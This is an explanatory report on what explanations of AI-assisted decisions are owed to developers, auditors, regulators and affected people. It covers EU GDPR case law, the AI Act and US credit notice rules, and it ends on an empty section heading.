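# What Developers, Auditors, Regulators and Affected People Are Owed as an Explanation of an AI Decision

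## What is an explanation for, and who asks for one?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, for a particular reader, of how an AI system works or why it produced a particular result. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a treatment. Most of these systems learn from past data, and they can have so many parameters that even their developers cannot tell from inspecting them why one case came out as it did. Researchers in the field of explainable AI develop methods for producing explanations, and laws in the European Union and the United States require various parties to provide them. Both the laws and the people asking for explanations differ on who must explain what to whom.

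### One refusal and five readers

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an imaginary example. A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account applies for a loan. A model that takes her age, income and balance as inputs rejects her application. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000 before applying again.

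The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. The message covers both but is of little use to anyone else. The bank employee who handles the file needs to know how well the model performs on applicants like her to decide whether to rely on the score. The developer wants to know whether anything is broken. For example, a fault in the training data may have led the model to mark down applicants with small balances. An auditor wants to know whether the system works as documented. If the documentation states that age has no influence on the result, the auditor can check whether the score stays the same when only the age changes. The regulator wants to know whether the refusal is lawful, which may depend on how the bank treated thousands of other applicants.

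*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list: developers, "operators" such as doctors and bankers, "validators" such as auditors and compliance officers, and the "subjects" of decisions. It describes developers as knowing the technology well but the field of use poorly, operators as knowing the field well but the technology poorly, and subjects as knowing little of either. Regulators would presumably count as validators, but they can compel disclosure, while auditors usually work from what the client hands over.

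The readers' needs can also conflict. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that has 200 milliseconds to score a transaction and explain the score. Compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs from which they can later reconstruct the decision to block any payment. Fraud analysts need explanations they can understand quickly, so that they override the right cases. Developers need detail that helps them find clusters of false alarms.

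Much of this thinking goes back to Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, who were dissatisfied with lists of roles. A doctor and a patient can both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, they pointed out, though the two need different explanations. They therefore separated what people know from what they are trying to do, and listed seven objectives:

- debugging or improving a model
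- checking compliance
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how one's data are used
- learning about a subject
- contesting a decision

People in different jobs can share these objectives. Lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it hurt. The bank employee has at least two of the objectives, since after deciding whether to trust the score she may have to justify the refusal to the applicant. It is therefore safer to distinguish five questions than five readers, because the same person may ask any of them.

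### Understandable and faithful

An explanation is *understandable* if its intended reader can follow and use it. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the system, or the whole decision process, actually did. An explanation can have either quality without the other:

- Understandable but unfaithful: "Your account balance was too low", when the model in fact marked the applicant down for her age.
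- Faithful but not understandable: a printout of every weight in the model, handed to the applicant.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer write in *Get Your Act Together* (2023) that even the weights of a linear regression, one of the simplest models, will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

In the definition of understandable, "use" is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose the applicant decides to save $5,000 a year for two years. She is now assuming, as Günther and colleagues observe, that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that a balance above $14,000 would do at least as well as exactly $14,000. The bank promises neither in its message, so her plan may fail even if she follows the advice exactly.

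*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) breaks faithfulness into three parts: the explanation includes only features that influence the output, leaves out only irrelevant ones, and covers the model's full rationale. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from completeness. The distinction is useful because a sentence naming one main cause can be correct and still leave out nearly everything. The paper also separates correctness from "coherence", the fit between an explanation and what the reader already believes. A loan officer who finds an explanation plausible has learned that it is coherent, but checking whether it is faithful takes a separate test, which the reader can seldom run.

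### What the explanation is about

A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the system as a whole. Fresz and colleagues give "The loan was refused because of a low income" as an example of a local explanation and "every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" as an example of a global one. According to Dhar and colleagues, the applicant and the bank's employee mostly need local explanations, while developers and auditors mostly need global ones. The law makes a similar distinction. A rejected applicant has an interest in the reasons for her own case, whereas a question about a product's safety concerns the model's behaviour in general.

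Explaining the model is also different from explaining the decision process around it. In many lending systems the model supplies only a score. People choose the data source and the score below which the bank refuses an applicant, and an employee may be able to overrule the result. Suppose the applicant's score clears the threshold, but the employee turns her down because a payslip looks altered. Even an accurate explanation of her score would then give the wrong reason for the refusal.

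Definitions of faithfulness in the technical literature usually require an explanation to be faithful to the model, so they miss this case. In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024) start from the whole chain of data processing, including chains that are only partly automated. They developed their scheme with industry partners, using loan applications and the allocation of school places as case studies.

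### The main types of explanation

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a trained person to follow its calculation directly. Examples are a short decision tree and a linear formula with a handful of inputs. A tree with thousands of branches is not interpretable in practice, even though each branch is easy to understand.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method, applied after the model has given its result. Such methods work on models that nobody could follow directly, but Gyevnar and colleagues note that the explanation may distort how the model reached its decision.

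*Feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the result. The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which splits a score into contributions that add up exactly:

score = average score + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d

Each of the d inputs has its own share, Φ. To use invented numbers, if the average score is 0.60 and the shares are −0.25 for the balance, +0.05 for income and −0.05 for age, this applicant scores 0.35, below a threshold of 0.50.

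A *counterfactual explanation*, such as the bank's advice about $14,000, states what would have had to be different for the result to change. If the bank refuses every score below a threshold t, the method looks for a case close to the applicant's whose score is t or higher. This appeals to companies because it gives the applicant something to act on while keeping the workings of the model secret. But it does not show *how* the model reached its result, a limit that Tsakalakis and colleagues stress.

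Developers can also use tools that trace a model's internal components. Dhar and colleagues match these tools mainly to developers, and suggest counterfactuals for the people a decision affects.

### Four bodies of law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, places duties on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to process the data. In the loan case, this is normally the bank. When a decision is solely automated and has serious effects, the controller owes the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that some form of explanation is due.

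The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to *high-risk systems*. These include AI in certain regulated products under Annex I and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which the legal news site Mondaq notes include credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Providers must give deployers instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear" information, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. Holistic AI's *Article 14* says they must also supply the system in a form that lets the staff who oversee it interpret its output and stay alert to over-reliance.

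Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, affected people can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This wording covers the process around the model as well as the model itself. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Borrowers may already have it under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which, as quoted by Tsakalakis and colleagues, provides for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated credit assessment.

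Authorities get much more information. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to draw up technical documentation for national authorities and for *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and data sets where their work requires it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have not been enough.

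Most of these duties do not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does list the classification that Article 86 depends on. If a bank refuses an applicant in December 2026, the applicant therefore probably cannot invoke Article 86.

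In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an *adverse action notice*. The notice must give the *principal reasons*, meaning the specific main reasons for the decision, or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or an AI system made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires additional disclosures if the lender relied on a credit report.

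Medical device rules focus mainly on clinicians and regulators. In the United States, developers of many AI devices must submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale and supply labelling for users. Non-binding FDA guidance recommends what to disclose about matters such as a device's performance and limits. None of this gives patients a right to the reasons for an individual result. Patients in the EU also face a gap, because Article 86 covers only Annex III systems and many AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead.

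The table shows what each reader can expect under each body of law. A dash means the law has no general duty to inform that reader about the system or its decisions.

| Reader | GDPR | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US credit law | US medical device rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Role of the system and main elements of the decision (Annex III uses) | Principal reasons for the refusal | – |
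| User (bank and its staff, clinician) | – | Instructions for use; means to interpret the output | – | Labelling |
| Developer | – | Information from suppliers of models and components | – | – |
| Auditor | Compliance information from a company processing data for the controller | Technical documentation, for notified bodies | – | – |
| Regulator | Information it needs for its tasks | Documentation and data sets; source code on conditions | Lender's records, including the reasons given | Evidence submitted before sale |

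The developer's row is nearly empty because developers usually already have the model, except when they build on someone else's. The auditor's entry under the AI Act applies only to some systems. The July 2026 amendment lists the types that notified bodies may assess, including Annex I products and biometric systems but not credit scoring. An outside auditor of a bank's scoring model will generally see the model's documents only if the bank or the developer agrees to share them.

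## What must a person in the EU be told about an automated decision?

If a bank in the EU refuses a loan using software alone, the applicant can demand an explanation of how the bank used her data to reach that result. This right comes from the GDPR, and in 2025 the Court of Justice settled much of what the explanation must include. If an employee meaningfully influenced the decision, the GDPR gives the applicant far less, but she can use the 2023 consumer credit directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers similar decisions outside consumer credit, such as hiring, but people probably cannot rely on it yet.

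### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits a controller from taking a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human involvement. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

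A decision covered by Article 22 stays covered even if an employee approves every score without reading it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out the duty to inform. A controller must volunteer the information whether it collects data from the person directly (Article 13) or gets it elsewhere (Article 14), and the person can also ask for it at any time (Article 15). All three articles require the controller to tell the person that automated decision-making takes place, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain what the processing means for them. The controller owes this "at least" where Article 22 covers the decision. Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, intelligible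 and in plain language.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Recital 71 lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" alongside the rights to human intervention and to challenge the outcome, but Article 22(3) contains only those other rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

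In 2017 and 2018 scholars argued over what this omission meant. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, held that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in a 2017 article in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*. Part of their argument was that Articles 13 and 15 use the same words. A notice under Article 13 normally goes out before any decision exists, so it can describe only how the system works in general. They reasoned that Article 15 should therefore require the same general description, even when the person asks after a refusal.

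Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. For example, someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know something about why it happened. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the remedy people needed.

On the narrow reading, a bank could answer every rejected applicant's request with the same sentence, such as "We consider age, income and account balance." The wide reading required the bank to tell each applicant something about her own result.

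In the guidelines they revised in February 2018, the data protection authorities advised controllers to find simple ways of telling people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used, and said that complexity did not excuse a failure to do so. Controllers did not have to disclose the full algorithm, but they should name the factors they took into account and the weight of each "on an aggregate level", meaning across applicants in general.

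### Credit scores as decisions

People who wanted to know about a credit score faced another obstacle. A credit bureau often calculates the score, and a bank or phone company then decides whether to offer a contract. The bureau could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit bureau. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises the ruling. The automated calculation of a person's ability to meet future payments is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, performs or ends a contract with that person. The bureau is therefore responsible for explaining the logic of the score. The Court also confirmed that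 Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The test still leaves room for argument. A phone company that rejects everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it. A bank whose staff weigh the score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant may not, and in that case it is doubtful whether the bureau has to explain.

*SCHUFA* also left open how much the bureau has to explain. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in that case, had proposed that people receive sufficiently detailed explanations of the calculation method and the reasons for a given result. Pikamäe thought trade secrets could justify withholding the algorithm, but never withholding all information. The Court took up this question fourteen months later, in a dispute over a phone contract.

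### The refused phone contract

An Austrian woman, identified in court documents as CK, wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how the bureau had assessed her, it sent her a score indicating very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and the statement about weighting could hardly both be true of the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

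The case took years. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to disclose meaningful information about the logic, and the bureau went to court, pleading trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had infringed Article 15, and that decision became final. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, then rejected CK's application on the ground that the bureau had already told her enough, though it had added nothing since the decision. CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court of Vienna, which needed to know exactly what to order. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the bureau should hand over:

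- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (whether, for instance, all ages from 30 to 35 count alike)

The expert also wanted the bureau to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check these disclosures. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation. CK could then have run the formula on other people's data and seen whether it gave their actual scores.

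The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all this. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### What the Court required

The Court began by comparing translations of the phrase "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The German and English words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller has to satisfy all of them. It interpreted "logic" in a similar way, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, whose words translate as "procedure" and "principles".

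The Court then considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can do this only if they understand the reasons for the decision. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This settled the main point of the scholars' dispute in favour of the wide reading. Recital 71 supported the conclusion, but the Court based the right on Article 15 itself, which is binding.

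The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the controller used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

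The Court said that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be transparent and intelligible enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. The Court gave it as one example, without ruling out other forms, and left the Vienna court to decide whether it would suffice.

Most of the items on the expert's list were therefore not required. The expert had believed that CK needed the formula and an account of how the bureau valued each input to understand her profile, but the Court considered a complex formula alone to be of little use to her. A controller may still choose to provide one. Richard de la Tour had no objection to technical details if they came with an explanation the person could follow.

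If the loan applicant from the earlier example lived in the EU, she might be told: "We calculated a score from your age, income and account balance. You scored 0.35, and we refuse applications below 0.50. With a balance of $14,000 and everything else unchanged, you would have passed." If all of this is true, it probably satisfies the judgment, but it would not tell her that her age had counted slightly against her. Richard de la Tour would have required controllers to describe the criteria and their weighting, which would have revealed this. The Court's wording does not expressly require that description.

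The judges also addressed the contradiction in CK's case. If it arose because the bureau had never given her the profile it prepared for the phone company, she could get that profile through her ordinary right of access to personal data. If the two results really differed, the bureau had to explain why. A general remark about equal weighting would not be enough, because its duty to explain covers the assessment that led to the refusal.

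### Can the person check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can tell whether the decision really rested on what the controller disclosed. The judges feared that otherwise any controller could give out false information and make the right of access useless, and what the bureau had sent CK gave them reason to.

In Richard de la Tour's view, the information should be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

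The Court answered this question together with two others, and its joint answer contains no such requirement. The person may demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The only passage about verification concerns the accuracy of the *personal data* that went into the decision. People can check those data under the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which gives them access to the data themselves. This access can show a person that a bureau recorded the wrong income, but not that it misdescribed what it did with the right one.

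The Court neither granted nor expressly rejected a right to verify the explanation. A controller could argue that the omission was deliberate, because when the judges recognised the right to an explanation, they cited point 67 of the Advocate General's opinion but not point 68, which contains the verification requirement. Against that, the words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, and a right to a true explanation is of little use if nobody can detect a false one.

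At present, detection falls mainly to authorities and courts. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs from the controller, including material the person never sees. But someone must first suspect a problem. CK did because a company had refused her a €10 contract while the bureau was telling her that her credit was very good, but an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has no such warning.

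### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. EU law protects business information as a trade secret if the information is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data when that would compromise such a secret.

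The Court rejected the Austrian rule because EU law requires authorities to weigh the competing interests case by case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than is necessary to protect the person's rights.

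The controller can thus no longer decide the matter alone, but the person may still receive less information than the authority has seen. The Vienna court had pointed out that someone who never receives the details cannot use them to contest the decision. Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because controllers do not have to explain their algorithms in technical detail. That is plausible for a short statement about which data mattered, but less so for the list of other people's scores that CK's expert wanted, which would expose both third parties' data and the workings of the model.

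### Enforcement since the judgment

Courts began applying the ruling within months. On 28 May 2025, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks, Rijo reports. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

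The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest sanction in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

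The authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty under Article 13 to inform drivers about automated decisions. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, had passed on the drivers' complaint. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations fell under Article 22 because no human had taken part in them. Under Article 13, Uber owed its drivers the information whether or not they asked for it.

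Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a company spokesperson said that Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and that its policies include human reviews. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so the total gives little idea of how much a company would be fined for a poor explanation if its automated decisions were otherwise lawful.

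The same authority is working on the most detailed official advice so far on what to tell people. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a draft of 21 April 2026 on the content, timing and presentation of explanations. The draft is 31 pages long and has examples ranging from online car hire to loan assessments, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). It also covers the distinction between general and specific explanations, the subject of the 2017 dispute. The authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

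Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the new text would expressly allow controllers to automate a decision fully even where a human could have made it. In August 2026 the outlet still described the law as in flux. The proposal would mainly affect when controllers may automate decisions. If Articles 13 to 15 keep their references to Article 22, controllers would still have to explain those decisions, and would presumably have more of them to explain.

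### Decisions in which a human takes part

Many lenders and employers use a score as one input and leave the final decision to an employee. The GDPR's right to an explanation usually does not cover these decisions, unless the employee merely approves what the software proposes or the score comes from a bureau that the lender relies on heavily. Two newer laws do not require the decision to be "solely" automated.

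Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies when a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

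A directive takes effect through national laws, so the details can differ between countries, and some countries may pass their laws late. In April 2026, five months after the deadline for adopting those laws, the Dutch data protection authority was still advising the finance minister on a draft decree (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026)).

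Article 86 of the AI Act covers more than credit decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

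| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Significant decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system |
| Who must explain | Controller, which can be a credit bureau | Lender | Deployer |
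| What they must explain | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |
| In application | Since May 2018 | Since 20 November 2026, through national law | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably not usable yet |

The differences matter when a human overrules a model. Suppose again that an applicant's score clears the threshold but an employee rejects her because a payslip looks altered. The GDPR right does not apply because a person made the decision. Under Article 18(8), she can learn how the lender assessed her and what part the automated processing played. The wording of Article 86 fits her case best because "the main elements of the decision" would have to include the payslip.

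Under Article 86(3), she could rely on that article's right to an explanation only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR normally comes first, and for a consumer loan, the credit directive does. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can still fill gaps, for example if the explanation due under another law does not cover the human part of the decision. The size of those gaps will depend on how courts interpret the other laws.

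Of the three rights, only the GDPR's clearly applied in CK's case, and it applied whatever technology the bureau used. Her phone contract was probably not a credit agreement, so the directive would not have helped her. Article 86 would have applied only if the bureau used an AI system. Under the AI Act's definition, such a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which a simple formula with equal weights might not do.

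### When does Article 86 begin to apply?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (to December 2027 for Annex III systems). Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since then.

One argument for reading this literally is that the legislators justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities, and a bank needs neither to tell an applicant what role a score played. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed Section 1. Those rules also exempt systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk, so finding a use on that list does not establish that the system is high-risk.

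A change to Article 111(2) creates a greater difficulty. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the date the postponed rules apply, the Act will bind its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. This includes every high-risk system in use in December 2026. A company that keeps an older system unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

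The preamble to the amendment explains this exemption in terms of selling and certifying products. An affected person could therefore argue that the exemption was never meant to cover a deployer's duty to explain its own decisions. But the article itself makes no such distinction, so the company has the stronger argument on the wording.

Job candidates stand to lose the most from the delay. If software ranks a candidate low and a recruiter then studies the file and rejects her, the decision is not solely automated, and the credit directive does not apply. She can ask for her personal data under the GDPR, which should include the score. She would need Article 86 to get an explanation of how the score contributed to her rejection.

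## What must a US lender tell a rejected applicant?

A US lender must tell a rejected applicant its principal reasons for rejecting her, but these can be very brief. It has to name the factors that counted against her, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they did.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. Congress added the notice requirement in 1976. The detailed rules are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on them.

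### What the notice must contain

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A customer is also entitled to reasons if a lender closes her account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise her credit limit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that requiring lenders to explain their decisions discourages discrimination and helps applicants improve their credit or have a mistake corrected.

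Under Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a rejection just by citing its internal policies or telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score. A true statement such as "You scored 45 and needed 60" is therefore not enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

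The lender's explanation must be faithful, even if the true reason will puzzle the applicant. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". If the age of her car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must tell her so, though she may see no connection between it and her ability to repay.

The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", so the applicant with the car may never learn whether an older or newer car would have helped her. The GDPR requires more when software alone refuses a loan.

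### When a person and a score both play a part

When a lender combines a score with an employee's judgment, as many do, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee rejects her because her payslip looks altered, the lender must give reasons from the employee's review, even if the score used some of the same factors. If her score falls into a middle band and an employee reviews her application and rejects it, the reasons must come from both stages.

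Some lenders also refuse applicants automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy. They must disclose that specific fact.

The notice thus covers the whole decision process, including the human part, which the GDPR's right to an explanation usually doesn't cover. The human part is harder to verify because an examiner can recalculate a score but has to rely on the file and the employee's word for the employee's reasons.

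### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that relies on a credit report to tell the applicant it did so. If the lender also used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). The Act, as quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), requires the lender to list the key factors in order of their effect on the score.

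Key factors explain a score, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision. If a short credit history lowered an applicant's score, but the lender refused her because her income was too small for the loan, then "length of credit history" is a key factor and "income" is the principal reason. The commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. Telling the applicant that the lender obtained a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the report showed unpaid debts and the lender refused her because of them, the lender must name the debts as the reason.

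The FCRA also applies outside lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives employment and insurance applications as examples. An employer that rejects a candidate because of a consumer report must therefore give her a notice, but it does not have to tell her the principal reasons for its decision, because the ECOA applies only to lenders.

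### One score, two sets of reasons

The commentary lets lenders choose how to select the principal reasons from a score. One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another is to use the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

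An invented scorecard shows how much the choice can matter. It adds up an applicant's points for four factors, and she needs 60 to pass. One factor is card utilisation, the share of her card limits that she is using. Lower utilisation earns more points, up to 30.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, just above the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
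| Payment record | 18 | 20 | −2 | 22 | −4 |
| Card utilisation | 12 | 20 | −8 | 15 | −3 |
| Length of history | 9 | 12 | −3 | 16 | −7 |
| Recent inquiries | 6 | 12 | −6 | 8 | −2 |
| Total | 45 | 64 | −19 | 61 | −16 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares her with all applicants, it will name card utilisation and recent inquiries. If it compares her with people who only just passed, it will name length of history and payment record. The two notices share no reasons, though both explain the same refusal and follow a method that the commentary approves. If the lender gave four reasons, both notices would list the same factors in a different order.

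The difference arises because people who only just pass also earn few points for utilisation and inquiries. They make up for it with longer histories and better payment records, where this applicant falls furthest behind them. That comparison seems closer to what she wants to know, since it shows what separates her from people who narrowly qualified for a loan. But the commentary does not recommend one comparison over the other or require the lender to tell her which it used.

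### Both methods are Shapley attributions

The differences in the table are also feature attributions of the kind that SHAP produces. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that contributed to it. For a credit score, the calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the average points of a reference group.
2. Replace the group's average for each factor with the applicant's own points, one factor at a time, and record how much the total changes at each step.
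3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors, and average the changes recorded for each factor.

In a score that simply adds up points, the order makes no difference. Starting from the average of 64 for all applicants, replacing utilisation first lowers the total to 56, a change of −8. If the lender replaces inquiries first, the total falls to 58, and replacing utilisation then lowers it to 50, again a change of −8. The Shapley value of each factor is therefore just a subtraction:

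Φ_j = s_j − m_j

Here s_j is the applicant's points for factor j, and m_j is the reference group's average for that factor. Added to the group's average total, the values give the applicant's score under either method:

- All applicants: 64 − 2 − 8 − 3 − 6 = 45
- Just above the pass mark: 61 − 4 − 3 − 7 − 2 = 45

Both cases use the same formula with different reference groups. The reasons applicants receive from a lender using SHAP therefore depend on which reference group the lender chooses, and it could choose the one that produces the less awkward reasons. Requiring accuracy does not prevent this, because both sets of differences are accurate. In models whose factors interact, a factor's effect also depends on the values of the others, so the subtraction no longer works.

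### What would have changed the result?

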